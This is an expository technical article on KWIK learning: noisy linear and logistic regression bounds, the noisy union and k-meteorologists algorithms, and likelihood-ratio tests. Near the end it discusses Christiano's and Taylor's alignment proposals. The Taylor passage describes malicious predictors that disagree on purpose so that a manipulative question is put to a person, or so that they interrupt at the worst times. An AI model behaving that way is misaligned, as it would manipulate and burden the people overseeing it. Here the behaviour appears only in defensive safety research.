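A KWIK learner checks whether the data determine the cost of each segment. The bottom route contains a segment with features [0, 1, 1], which is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0]. Its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are, and the bottom route does cost 14. The top route contains a segment with features [0, 0, 1], which is not a linear combination of the observed segments, so the learner outputs ⊥. An agent that provisionally treats unknown segments as free, much as R-MAX treats unknown actions as maximally rewarding, will try the top route next. It finds that the segment costs 0 and that the top route is the cheapest of the three.

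In general, if a new input is a linear combination of earlier inputs, the learner predicts the same combination of their targets. Otherwise it replies ⊥. Each ⊥ therefore adds an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. There can be at most d such inputs in d dimensions, so the KWIK bound is d.

### Why noise spoils the rule

Suppose the learner has seen the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) once each and must now predict the target at (0, 1). The new input is 100 times the second minus 100 times the first, so the noise-free rule would give a prediction. But the prediction would multiply the noise in both observations by 100, making its typical error about 141 times that of a single observation.

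Larger coefficients make the prediction noisier. Suppose the learner writes x as a combination of earlier inputs with coefficients q₁, q₂, and so on, and combines their observed outputs in the same way. If each observation has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction has standard deviation σ‖q‖, where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + …). When the same input has come up m times before, the best coefficients are 1/m each, so the prediction is an ordinary average with standard deviation σ/√m.

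### Strehl and Littman's two tests

Strehl and Littman's *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2008) presents the first KWIK algorithm for the noisy problem, which builds on this measure. The paper assumes that inputs and weights have length at most 1, that observations lie between −1 and 1, and that the noise averages zero at every input. The environment may be adaptive. Strehl and Littman wanted an agent to be able to learn the dynamics of an environment with continuous states, where it can't visit every state.

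The learner stores the inputs at which it replied ⊥ as the rows of a matrix X. The eigenvectors of XᵀX are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue measures how much data the learner has in that direction. Ten observations at the same input of length 1 give an eigenvalue of 10. The algorithm counts a direction as well observed if its eigenvalue is at least 1, and splits the new input x accordingly:

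- q̄ holds the coefficients that reproduce the well-observed part of x from earlier inputs. A small ‖q̄‖ means that the learner has plenty of similar data.
- v̄ holds the components of x in the barely observed directions. A small ‖v̄‖ means that x hardly involves them.

The learner answers θ̂·x if ‖q̄‖ ≤ α₁ and ‖v̄‖ ≤ α₂, where the thresholds α₁ and α₂ depend on ε, δ and d. Here θ̂ is the vector of length at most 1 with the smallest sum of squared errors on the stored data. Otherwise, the learner replies ⊥ and stores the new observation.

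For example, suppose the learner has seen the input (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 0.5) once, so that the eigenvalues are 100 and 0.25. For the new input (0.8, 0.6), ‖q̄‖ is 0.8/√100 = 0.08 and ‖v̄‖ is 0.6. The estimate of the first weight is quite good, but the output for this input also depends heavily on the second weight, so the learner replies ⊥.

Two lemmas show that an answer that passes both tests is accurate. They use the total disagreement between θ̂ and the true weights on the m stored inputs:

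Δ² = Σ [(θ − θ̂)·xᵢ]²

The first lemma says that wrong weights which disagree a lot with the true ones fit the data worse. For any fixed θ̂, if Δ² ≥ 2√(8m ln(2/δ)) + z, then with high probability the squared error of θ̂ exceeds that of θ by more than z. The second connects the stored data to the new input:

|(θ − θ̂)·x| ≤ ‖q̄‖Δ + 2‖v̄‖

Suppose the learner answers and is wrong by more than ε. With α₂ = ε/4, the barely observed directions account for at most ε/2 of the error. The rest must come from ‖q̄‖Δ, so Δ is at least ε/(2α₁). If this bound is large enough for the first lemma to apply, θ̂ fits the data worse than θ, which contradicts the choice of θ̂ as the best fit.

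The lemma assumes a fixed θ̂, but the learner picks θ̂ after seeing the data. Strehl and Littman therefore cover the possible weights with a fine grid and apply the union bound to the grid points. The number of grid points is exponential in d, which raises the threshold for Δ² to about √(dm), ignoring logarithms. The learner replies ⊥ about d/α₁² times, so m is about d/α₁² and the threshold is about d/α₁. The contradiction requires ε²/α₁² to exceed d/α₁, so α₁ has to be about ε²/d. Substituting this into d/α₁² gives a KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted.

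The fourth power comes from the √m in the first lemma, which is larger than necessary. Noise affects the comparison of squared errors only through a sum in which each noise term is multiplied by the disagreement between θ̂ and θ at that input, and the standard deviation of this sum is proportional to Δ. If θ̂ and θ nearly agree on the stored data, noise has little effect on which of them fits better. Accounting for this lowers the required Δ² from √(dm) to about d, which allows α₁² to be about ε²/d and reduces the bound to order d²/ε².

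### A simpler algorithm and a gap in its proof

*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) replaced the two tests with one. Its learner starts with d imaginary observations, one for each feature, in which that feature is 1, the others are 0, and the observed value is 0. This regularization ensures that the regression always has a unique solution. The learner answers if ‖Qx‖ is below a threshold α₀ and otherwise replies ⊥, where Q = (I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the stored inputs.

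The error of an answer is the sum of a distortion from the imaginary observations, which is at most ‖Qx‖ times the length of θ, and a weighted sum of the past noise, in which the error ηᵢ has weight xᵀQxᵢ. Both are small when ‖Qx‖ is small. Walsh and colleagues bound the number of ⊥ replies using the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace starts at d, never becomes negative, and falls by at least α₀²/2 with each ⊥, so there are at most 2d/α₀² of them. With α₀ near ε², the bound is about d/ε⁴, which is smaller than Strehl and Littman's by a factor of d².

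The proof applies Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones. The inequality requires the weight on each error to be fixed before that error occurs. Here the weights depend on the new input x and on all the stored inputs, including later ones, and an adaptive environment can choose x and the later inputs after seeing the error. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) lists the paper among several that made this mistake.

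For example, suppose the learner has observed each of ten features separately 100 times, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimated weight is typically off by 0.1, and so is the answer for an input of length 1 chosen in advance. But an environment that knows the true weights and has seen the observations can calculate all ten errors and choose an input of length 1 that points in the same direction as the error vector. The errors then add up instead of partly cancelling, and the answer is off by about √10 × 0.1 = 0.32.

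The proof also seems to need a limit on how many questions the learner answers, since each answer adds another chance of error. It derives this limit from the shrinking trace, but the trace shrinks only when the learner replies ⊥, and a KWIK run may contain any number of answered questions. The conference abstract claimed better "complexity bounds" than before, while the abstract of the technical report by Walsh and colleagues claims the improvement only for computation and storage.

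### If the environment can't react

An oblivious environment can't choose its questions to match the noise. If the learner's decision to query also depends only on the inputs, then all the weights are fixed before the first observation, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each question. The Parametric BBQ ("bound on bias query") algorithm, from *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009), decides when to query in this way. Its labels are +1 and −1, and their average at x is θ·x.

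The algorithm also uses regularized regression, but it includes the current input in the matrix A = I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + xxᵀ. It computes r = xᵀA⁻¹x and s = ‖A⁻¹x‖, and the distortion is at most r + s. The noise contributes a weighted sum whose weights have length ‖q‖, and ‖q‖² is at most r. At step t the algorithm queries if

ε − r − s < ‖q‖√(2 ln(2t(t + 1)/δ))

where it replaces the left side by zero if it is negative. In other words, it queries unless the distortion and a generous allowance for noise fit within ε together. Each query therefore has an r of at least about ε²/ln(t/δ). The values of r over all N queries add up to at most d ln(1 + N/d), so N is on the order of d/ε² times logarithms. Walsh and colleagues lost a factor of 1/ε² because they counted with ‖Qx‖², while the variance of the noise in an answer depends on xᵀQx, which can be as large as ‖Qx‖ itself.

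For a run of T questions, the bound is (d/ε²) ln(T/δ) ln(ln(T/δ)/ε), up to a constant. With d = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a million questions, d/ε² is 1,000, and the two logarithms raise the total to about 96,000. They arise because the algorithm allows a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)) at step t, as when checking a coin's confidence interval after every toss. This requirement gets stricter with each step, so the algorithm may have to query again about an input it has already answered. The bound grows without limit as the run gets longer, so it isn't strictly a KWIK bound.

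Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 random points on the unit circle, with δ = 0.1. The number of queries grew in proportion to 1/ε², as predicted, but the largest error was far below ε and hardly changed as ε varied. They call the algorithm "dramatically underconfident". A designer who cares more about making few queries than about guaranteed accuracy could apparently set a much larger ε. However, random points are an easy test, and the guarantee is meant for harder sequences.

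### An interval that holds for every question at once

Work on linear bandits supplied what the adaptive case needed. In a linear bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and receives a random reward whose average is a linear function of the action's features. Its choices depend on past rewards, so the statistical difficulty is the same as with an adaptive environment. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári use the regularized estimate

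V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,  θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ zᵢxᵢ

where zᵢ is the observation at xᵢ and λ sets the weight of the imaginary observations. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights always lie in an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions with much data and wide in the others. It follows that, for every input x and at every time,

|θ̂·x − θ·x| ≤ β√(xᵀV⁻¹x),  β = R√(2 ln(√(det V/det λI)/δ)) + S√λ

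Here S is an upper limit on the length of θ, and R describes the size of the noise. For observations of 0 or 1, R is ½. The determinant det V grows as data accumulate.

The proof extends the one for the coin, in which s multiplied the excess number of heads. Here the excess is a vector, Σ ηᵢxᵢ, and a vector ν takes the place of s. For each ν, the exponential of ν·Σηᵢxᵢ/R − ½Σ(ν·xᵢ)² has a mean of at most 1 at any time, however the environment chooses the inputs, because it must choose each input before the noise at that input occurs. The best ν depends on data that don't exist yet, so the proof averages over all ν with a bell-shaped weighting. The average has an explicit formula containing the determinant, and applying Markov's inequality to it gives the bound at any one time. Applying the same argument at the first time the bound would fail shows that it holds at all times simultaneously.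 *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, a 2026 paper on linear bandits, relies on a bound of this form and proves it with the same averaging.

This gives a KWIK learner directly. Let m(x) = β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) be the margin of error at x. The learner replies ⊥ when m(x) > ε and updates V and θ̂ only then. Steps at which it makes a prediction count as inputs of zero, which leave V unchanged, so β depends on the number of ⊥ replies and not on the length of the run. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) makes the same observation for a process with a single feature that skips some of its steps.

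To count the ⊥ replies, follow the determinant:

1. Adding an input x multiplies det V by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x. The learner adds x only if xᵀV⁻¹x > ε²/β², so each ⊥ multiplies the determinant by more than 1 + ε²/β².
2. β only increases, so using its final value, N replies multiply the determinant by at least (1 + ε²/β²)^N.
3. If inputs have length at most 1, N of them can multiply the determinant by at most (1 + N/(λd))^d. The growth is fastest when they cover all directions equally.
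4. Comparing the two gives N ≤ d ln(1 + N/(λd))/ln(1 + ε²/β²), which is roughly (β²/ε²) d ln(1 + N/(λd)).

This is the elliptical potential argument, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace versions of it back to 1979. β² grows in proportion to d and ln(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors, so the KWIK bound is about (d² + d ln(1/δ))/ε². The constants are large. For d = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, λ = 1, S = 1 and observations of 0 or 1, solving the inequality in step 4 gives a bound of about 436,000.

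| Learner | Environment | Rate | d = 10, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strehl and Littman | adaptive | d³/ε⁴ | 10,000,000 |
| Walsh and colleagues | adaptive, but the proof has a gap | d/ε⁴ | 100,000 |
| Parametric BBQ | oblivious | d/ε², times ln T | 1,000 |
| Confidence ellipsoid | adaptive | d²/ε² | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the methods scale and not how many queries they would make.

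An earlier result supports the rate of d²/ε². Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2010), in *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers*, also allow an adaptive environment and prove a margin of error that holds at every step. Their learner predicts which of two labels is more likely, and it queries only when the margin of error leaves that in doubt. It makes at most about d² log²(T/δ)/ε² queries, plus the number of questions on which θ·x lies within ε of zero. An imitator couldn't use this rule unchanged, because an imitator needs the probability and not only the more likely choice. But if it queries whenever the margin of error exceeds ε, the same calculation still gives d² log²(T/δ)/ε², without the second term.

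Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that any learner needs on the order of d/ε² queries, even against an oblivious environment. The remaining gap of a factor of d comes from how many questions the learner must get right. In an endless run whose questions eventually cover every direction, the learner must answer every question after its last ⊥ to within ε, so its answers determine the whole vector θ to about that accuracy. N observations shared among d features leave an error of about √(d/N) in each weight, so the vector of d errors has length about d/√N. Reducing this length to ε takes d²/ε² observations. The ellipsoid is therefore optimal up to logarithms for a true KWIK bound, and even a non-adaptive environment can force that many ⊥ replies. Parametric BBQ does better only while the number of questions, T, is modest. Once ln T reaches d, the logarithm in its bound is as large as the extra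 factor of d.

### A person whose choice depends on rain and a heavy bag

In the fork example, suppose the left path is now sheltered and flat, and the person goes left with probability 0.5 × rain + 0.3 × bag. Here rain is 1 if it rains that day, bag is 1 if the person carries a heavy bag, and each is 0 otherwise. The imitator is told that the probability is linear in these two features, but not what the weights are. It observes 1 for left and 0 for right, and uses ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, λ = 1 and S = 1. At first, the person carries a heavy bag whenever it rains. Later, there are days with only one of the two. The table shows the margin of error for each kind of day.

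| Queries so far | Rain and bag | Rain only | Bag only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.56 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 927 with rain and bag | 0.100 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Another 1,157 with rain only | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Another 672 with bag only | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.100 |

After 927 queries the imitator can act on days with both, but its margin on days with only one is 2.15, which is useless for a probability. Its data determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight. After 1,157 days with rain only, it can estimate the probabilities for two of the three kinds of day to within 0.1. Subtracting one from the other predicts the third, but the errors partly add up, and the margin of 0.15 is still too wide.

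The margin for days with both has risen from 0.100 to 0.112, because β grows with the determinant. This needn't cause any new ⊥ replies, because all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability 99%, so the imitator can keep its earlier answer. Reducing λ to 0.1 would also help, cutting the first stage from 927 queries to about 610, since much of β comes from the allowance for imaginary observations.

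A coin learner needs 265 tosses at this accuracy and confidence. With a separate coin learner for each kind of day, the imitator would need 960 queries for these three, including the increase required by the union bound, instead of 2,756. Separate learners need fewer queries for up to seven kinds of day, but the linear model has the advantage when there are many. If rain and bag can take any value between 0 and 1, to represent drizzle and half-full bags, no number of separate coin learners is enough, but the linear learner needs no further queries. Its margin is a convex function of the features, so it is largest at a corner of the square of possible inputs, and it is now at most 0.1 at every corner. The linear learner's guarantee holds only if the person's probabilities are exactly linear in the features, not just approximately linear.

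Linear regression can recover probabilities that the imitator can't estimate by counting how often each effect occurs. Walsh and colleagues consider actions with several possible effects, some of which look the same in certain situations. For example, if an action makes an agent hold either object X or object Y, and the agent already holds both, an observer can't tell which effect occurred. The probability of an observed outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the effects that would produce it. This sum is a linear function whose features are 1 for those effects and 0 for the others, so regression can separate the individual probabilities by using observations from situations in which different sets of effects look alike.

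### More than two actions under a linear model

If the probability of each of n actions is linear in the features, the imitator can run one regression per action, all with the same V, because every query produces a 0 or 1 for every action. Requiring accuracy 2ε/n on each probability would multiply the number of queries by about n²/4, or 25 for ten actions. The argument about events from dice learning avoids most of this increase. The probability of any set of actions is also linear in the features, and its estimate is the sum of the estimates for the actions in the set. The margin holds for all sets at once if β is set for a failure probability of δ/2ⁿ and S is large enough for the weights of every set.

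Since β² then grows with d + n, the number of ⊥ replies is on the order of d(d + n)/ε². For ten features and ten actions, that is 200/ε² instead of 2,500/ε², again ignoring constants and logarithms. With a single feature that always equals 1, the number is on the order of n/ε², as in dice learning.

The estimates may not form a probability distribution, because some can be negative and they may not add up to 1. The imitator can instead act on the distribution closest to them in total variation. This may double its error, so it should aim for an error of at most ε/2 in the estimates.

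### What changes in a logistic model

A linear function can also leave the range from 0 to 1 for some inputs. The logistic model prevents this by making the log-odds linear in the features:

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x))

The learner no longer has a formula for θ̂ and has to search iteratively for the weights that make the observed choices most likely. More importantly, how much an observation reveals about the log-odds now depends on p. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0066 at log-odds of 5, where p = 0.993, so watching a person who nearly always does the same thing reveals little about the log-odds.

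Suppose rain adds 5 to the log-odds of going left and a heavy bag subtracts 5. After 1,000 days with only rain and 1,000 with only a bag, the imitator can estimate each probability with a standard error of about 0.003. On a day with both, the person is equally likely to go either way, but the imitator's estimate of that probability has a standard error of about 0.14, because it depends on the rare days when the person went the less likely way, about seven in every thousand. Under a linear model, the same data would give an estimate for a day with both with a standard error of 0.004.

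Even so, the KWIK bound needn't be much larger, because a learner that replies ⊥ on a day with both gets an observation where observations are informative. To first order, the learner can weight each stored input by its p(1 − p), which replaces V with H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, and use p(1 − p)β√(xᵀH⁻¹x) as its margin. The determinant argument with H again gives about d²/ε² replies of ⊥. The approximation works only once the log-odds are uncertain by less than about 1. Getting that far can take extra queries, a number that doesn't depend on ε but is proportional to the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 150 for log-odds up to 5. In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern for rewards, with the flatness of the curve affecting only a lower-order term.

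Margins like this one need a bound that uses each observation's actual variance instead of a fixed R, just as Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's for a coin by using the variance. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives bounds of this type that also do not depend explicitly on the number of features.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) studies when a learner with a logistic model should query an outcome and when it should predict the outcome instead. The paper's benchmark compares the size of θ·x with a threshold, because the likelier outcome is a safe guess when the log-odds are far from zero. An imitator can't save queries this way because it needs the probability itself.

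## Choosing among several candidate models of the demonstrator

A linear model gives an imitator reliable probabilities only if the person's behaviour is linear in the chosen features. Often a designer has several candidate models and doesn't know which one is right. At the fork, for example, the person's choice might depend only on the rain or only on the weight of the bag. The designer can give each model its own KWIK learner, but the imitator then has to work out which learner to trust.

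Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, illustrate the problem with a newcomer to a town that has k radio and TV stations. Every morning each station's meteorologist gives a probability of rain, and every evening the newcomer sees only whether it rained. Algorithms for learning from expert advice address a similar task, but they never abstain and are designed only to predict nearly as well overall as the best expert.

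When two models disagree about a noiseless output, observing it once eliminates at least one of them, as in enumeration. Li and colleagues give an example with two learners. One assumes that the target is the distance from the input to an unknown point on a line, and the other assumes that it is a linear function of the input. Both can explain a target of 2 at input 2 and a target of 4 at input 8. At input 1 the first learner predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3, so an observation of 3 eliminates the second. When the demonstrator chooses at random, one observation is not enough to eliminate a model.

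### Two learners that disagree

The noisy union algorithm, also from Li and colleagues, runs the learners side by side. With two of them, each has to meet an accuracy of ε/4 and a failure probability of δ/3. Each step goes like this:

1. If either learner replies ⊥, the algorithm replies ⊥ and passes the observation to whichever learner asked for it.
2. If both make predictions and these are at most ε apart, the algorithm answers with the midpoint.
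3. If the predictions are further apart, the algorithm replies ⊥ and adds (prediction − observation)² to each learner's total error.

After enough disagreements, the algorithm drops the learner with the larger total error. Until then, it can still answer when the two learners' predictions are at most ε apart, even without knowing which learner is right. It answers with the midpoint of the two predictions, which is at most ε/2 from the right learner's prediction. That prediction is at most ε/4 from the target, so the answer is off by at most 3ε/4.

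Suppose the person goes left 80% of the time in rain and 40% of the time otherwise, whatever the bag weighs, and that at first the bag is heavy exactly when it rains. The rain learner and the bag learner both estimate the probability of going left at about 0.8 on wet days and 0.4 on dry ones, so the algorithm can answer on either kind of day. On the first rainy day with a light bag, the rain learner predicts 0.8 and the bag learner predicts 0.4. Because these predictions disagree, the algorithm lets the person choose.

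Squared error is a suitable score because its average is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability. If the true probability is y, a prediction of b has an average squared error of (b − y)² + y(1 − y). On rainy days with a light bag, this average is 0.16 for the rain learner and 0.32 for the bag learner.

The number of disagreements needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality:

1. Let a be the right learner's prediction, b the other's, D the distance between them and z the observation. The right learner's squared error minus the other's is (a − b)(a + b − 2z).
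2. If a were exactly right, this difference would average −D². In fact a may be off by ε/4, but D is more than ε, so the error in a is less than D/4 and the average is still below −D²/2.
3. Since z is 0 or 1, the difference takes one of two values that are 2D apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the right learner ends up with the larger total is at most exp(−ΣD²/8), where the sum runs over the disagreements.
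4. Every D is more than ε, so after N disagreements this chance is below exp(−Nε²/8). Setting that equal to δ/3 gives N = (8/ε²) ln(3/δ).

The other two thirds of δ cover the chance that the learners fail. Both learners predict before the person chooses, so even an adaptive environment can't make their disagreement depend on the noise in that choice, and the bound still holds.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,275 disagreements. It assumes the predictions are never much more than ε apart. In the rain example they differ by 0.4, and 205 disagreements would bring exp(−ΣD²/8) down to δ/3. An algorithm that added up D² instead of counting disagreements could therefore stop much sooner.

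The learners also need more data of their own, because they have to be four times as accurate. A coin learner that needs 185 tosses alone at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 needs 3,830 as one of two learners in a noisy union.

### From two candidates to a hundred

Diuk and colleagues give the version for k learners, each with accuracy ε/8 and failure probability δ/(k + 1). If the highest and lowest predictions are at most ε apart, the algorithm predicts their midpoint. Otherwise it outputs ⊥ and, for every pair of learners whose predictions differ by at least ε/2, adds each learner's squared error to a running total for that pair. Once a pair has disagreed this much m times, the algorithm drops the learner with the larger total.

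A hundred learners form 4,950 pairs, but the number of ⊥ replies grows roughly with k and not with k². Whenever the predictions spread over more than ε, either the highest or the lowest is at least ε/2 from the right learner's prediction. Every such ⊥ therefore counts towards at least one of the k − 1 pairs that include the right learner. Each of these pairs can reach m only once, because the wrong learner then drops out. The algorithm itself adds at most (k − 1)m replies of ⊥, and with m on the order of (1/ε²) ln(k/δ) the full KWIK bound is

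B(ε, δ) = O((k/ε²) ln(k/δ)) + Σ Bᵢ(ε/8, δ/(k + 1))

where Bᵢ is the bound of learner i. If the candidates are fixed models with nothing to learn, the sum is zero.

No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than a constant factor. Diuk and colleagues prove this by arranging the inputs so that the learner has to eliminate the wrong models one at a time. In a simple case, the true model predicts 0.5 everywhere and each wrong model differs from it in just one situation, a different one for each model. An observation in one situation doesn't help rule out the models that differ elsewhere, so the learner faces k − 1 separate coin problems. Each takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, and the logarithm of k comes in because the learner has to get all of them right.

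The guarantee's constants make the threshold m large. With those from the 2011 journal version of the KWIK framework, m is about 156,000 per pair for 100 learners at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, nearly 48 times the count for two learners. Comparing predictions that differ by only ε/2 accounts for a factor of 4, and allowing for many comparisons triples the logarithm. The remaining factor of 4 comes from loose constants, since repeating the calculation for two learners with these settings gives about 39,000.

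With 99 wrong models and a threshold of 156,000, the learner can reply ⊥ up to about 15.5 million times. Using a separate coin learner for each situation would give a smaller bound unless there were more than about 22,000 situations. But the bound for a short list of models doesn't depend on the number of situations, so it also covers a person who never faces the same situation twice.

The worst case also requires the observations to expose the wrong models one at a time. If every wrong model differs from the right one by at least ε/2 whenever the algorithm replies ⊥, each observation counts towards all 99 pairs, and 156,000 replies of ⊥ are enough in total.

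Diuk and colleagues used far smaller settings in their experiments. One experiment simulated a ring of eight computers, where each machine's chance of failing depends on its own state and that of its two neighbours. The learner knew that at most three machines mattered, but not which three, so it had 56 candidate sets for each prediction. An imitator has the same problem if a person's choice depends on three of eight features. With a sample setting of only 50, the algorithm discovered the structure much faster than an earlier method whose bound grows with k². In a stock-trading simulation, a setting of 7 was enough for it to earn rewards within the margin of error of those earned by an algorithm that knew the structure from the start. They found that value by searching for the smallest one that worked, so it isn't guaranteed to work for other problems.

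### How a likelihood-ratio test gets by with fewer observations

Suppose one model assigns probability 0.5 to the person going left and another assigns 0.6. A likelihood-ratio test compares the probabilities the two models assign to all the person's choices so far. Each left multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.5 model by 0.5/0.6, and each right multiplies them by 0.5/0.4. If the 0.5 model is right, the logarithm of these odds grows on average by the KL divergence between the models, which is about 0.0204 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so the test needs about 226 choices on average to reach them.

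The learner can check these odds after every choice, whereas repeated checks make ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. If one model is true, the other model's likelihood divided by the true model's has an average of 1 at every step. The chance that this ratio ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, by an extension of Markov's inequality from a single step to the whole run.

The table compares the test with the noisy union at the same failure probability, 1/60, which is a third of 0.05. The predictions are just over 0.1 apart, because at exactly 0.1 the noisy union would output 0.55 without ever choosing between them.

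| Test | Observations |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy union with two learners | 3,275 |
| The same test if one model is exactly right | 819 |
| The same, using the normal approximation instead of Hoeffding's inequality | 453 |
| Likelihood ratio, stopping at odds of 60 to 1 | about 200 on average |

The largest reduction in observations comes from assuming that one model is exactly right. The noisy union allows the right learner to be off by ε/4, which halves the guaranteed difference in average squared error. This quadruples the number of observations, which grows with the inverse square of that difference. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for a further factor of nearly 2. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough accounts for the rest, but it reduces only the average number of observations. At odds of 100 to 1, about one run in a hundred takes more than 750 choices, and a KWIK bound has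 to cover such runs.

Comparing likelihoods also takes fewer choices when the demonstrator is predictable. If two models give an action probabilities of 0.02 and 0.12, which are again 0.1 apart, reaching odds of 100 to 1 for the right model takes about 66 choices on average when 0.02 is right and 38 when 0.12 is right. The noisy union's threshold is the same as for 0.5 and 0.6.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) builds a KWIK learner from such a test. The learner starts with a finite list of K models and drops a model once its likelihood falls below δ times the average likelihood of all K. It predicts with a mixture that gives more weight to models that have predicted well, and outputs ⊥ if any surviving model is too far from the mixture in Hellinger distance, after adjusting for starting weights. The predictions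 can cover any number of actions, so the method applies directly to the distribution of a person's choices.

For accuracy ε in total variation, the learner replies ⊥ at most O((K/ε²) ln(K/δ)) times, the same rate as for the k-meteorologists. The constants are smaller, so for 100 models at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is roughly a million, compared with 15.5 million. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their learner also needs fewer observations in practice, because it can drop an implausible model at any time instead of waiting for m disagreements. They only partly resolve the case of infinitely many models, since the bound then depends on the starting weight of the true model, which the learner doesn't know.

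Their protocol shows the learner every outcome, even after it has made a prediction. But an imitator that acts in the person's place never finds out what the person would have done. It can still use the test by counting only the steps at which it queried the person, as long as the models' predictions don't depend on choices it didn't see.

### Asking a person only when the models disagree

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how to choose which questions to put to a person. In his setup, a system predicts a person's answers to 100,000 questions a day by sampling from its estimate of how the person would respond, but the person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

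Picking the question at random would be very slow. If one prediction in 100,000 is bad, it takes 100,000 days on average to pick it, so a predictor that needs ten such corrections would have a million bad days. Christiano points out that a predictor with an explicit set of hypotheses can do much better by asking about the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. If good hypotheses make up at least a thousandth of the set, it will have at most 1,000 bad days. He doubts that any strategy can beat this in the worst case, where many equally likely models each make one odd prediction. The lower bound for the k-meteorologists problem relies on the same pattern.

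The figure of 1,000 seems to fit cases where a single answer can reveal a model's error. If the wrong models were off by only 0.1 in a probability near one half, each might take about 226 answers to rule out. At one answer a day, ruling out a thousand such models would take more than 600 years.

Christiano's open question concerns predictors that don't provide a list of hypotheses. One idea is to have the predictor look for questions it will answer badly. These are hard to identify when people answer at random, because even a perfect predictor often gives a low probability to the answer that comes up. The system would need to estimate how much better a good predictor would have done, and it has no obvious way to do that without access to the alternatives. Christiano also poses a harder version in which answering one question can involve exponentially many smaller ones. Someone estimating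 the number of 100-bit primes might ask how many begin with 10, then how many begin with 101, and so on, and one bad prediction could spoil the final estimate.

Asking the person the most contentious question can be unsafe if some of the predictors are malicious. Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes this problem, assuming that one of n predictors is good and the others may be arbitrarily bad. A bad predictor can deliberately disagree about a strange question of its choosing, and the system will then put that question to the person. This could be harmful if, for example, the question was designed to manipulate them.

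Taylor's remedy is to take questions in the order they arise. If the predictors that have scored well so far roughly agree, the system gives their shared answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, uses the person's answer and updates the scores. A bad predictor may still disagree with the others only on particular questions, but asking a question that would have come up anyway is unlikely to be dangerous. Taylor noted the similarity to KWIK learning and hoped for a proof that the number of questions grows not much faster than n. The noisy union's bound comes close, growing with n ln n if the good predictor's probabilities are accurate to within ε/8.

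Taylor acknowledges that the predictors may disagree at a moment when the system can't conveniently stop and ask. Under the noisy union's bound, with 100 predictors at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each bad predictor could cause up to 156,000 interruptions before the algorithm had to drop it, and it could cause them at the worst possible times.

Taylor's partial solution is for the system to predict which questions are likely to come up and ask about contentious ones in advance. A powerful search for such questions would bring back the original danger, because it might find one that a bad predictor had planted. Taylor therefore wants the search to consider only a modest number of possibilities and not look inside the predictors. KWIK-style algorithms generally still work with questions asked in advance, because they don't depend on where the inputs come from.

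### Beyond short lists and linear models

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses KWIK learning as a way for a system to notice when its training data are ambiguous. It uses an old parable about an army's neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to measure brightness. A KWIK learner that considered both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses would reply ⊥ to a bright picture of an American tank, and a person would then label it.

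Taylor and colleagues value KWIK because its guarantees don't require future inputs to resemble past ones, but they also say that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few features. In the parable, the learner replies ⊥ only because someone included tank type among its hypotheses.

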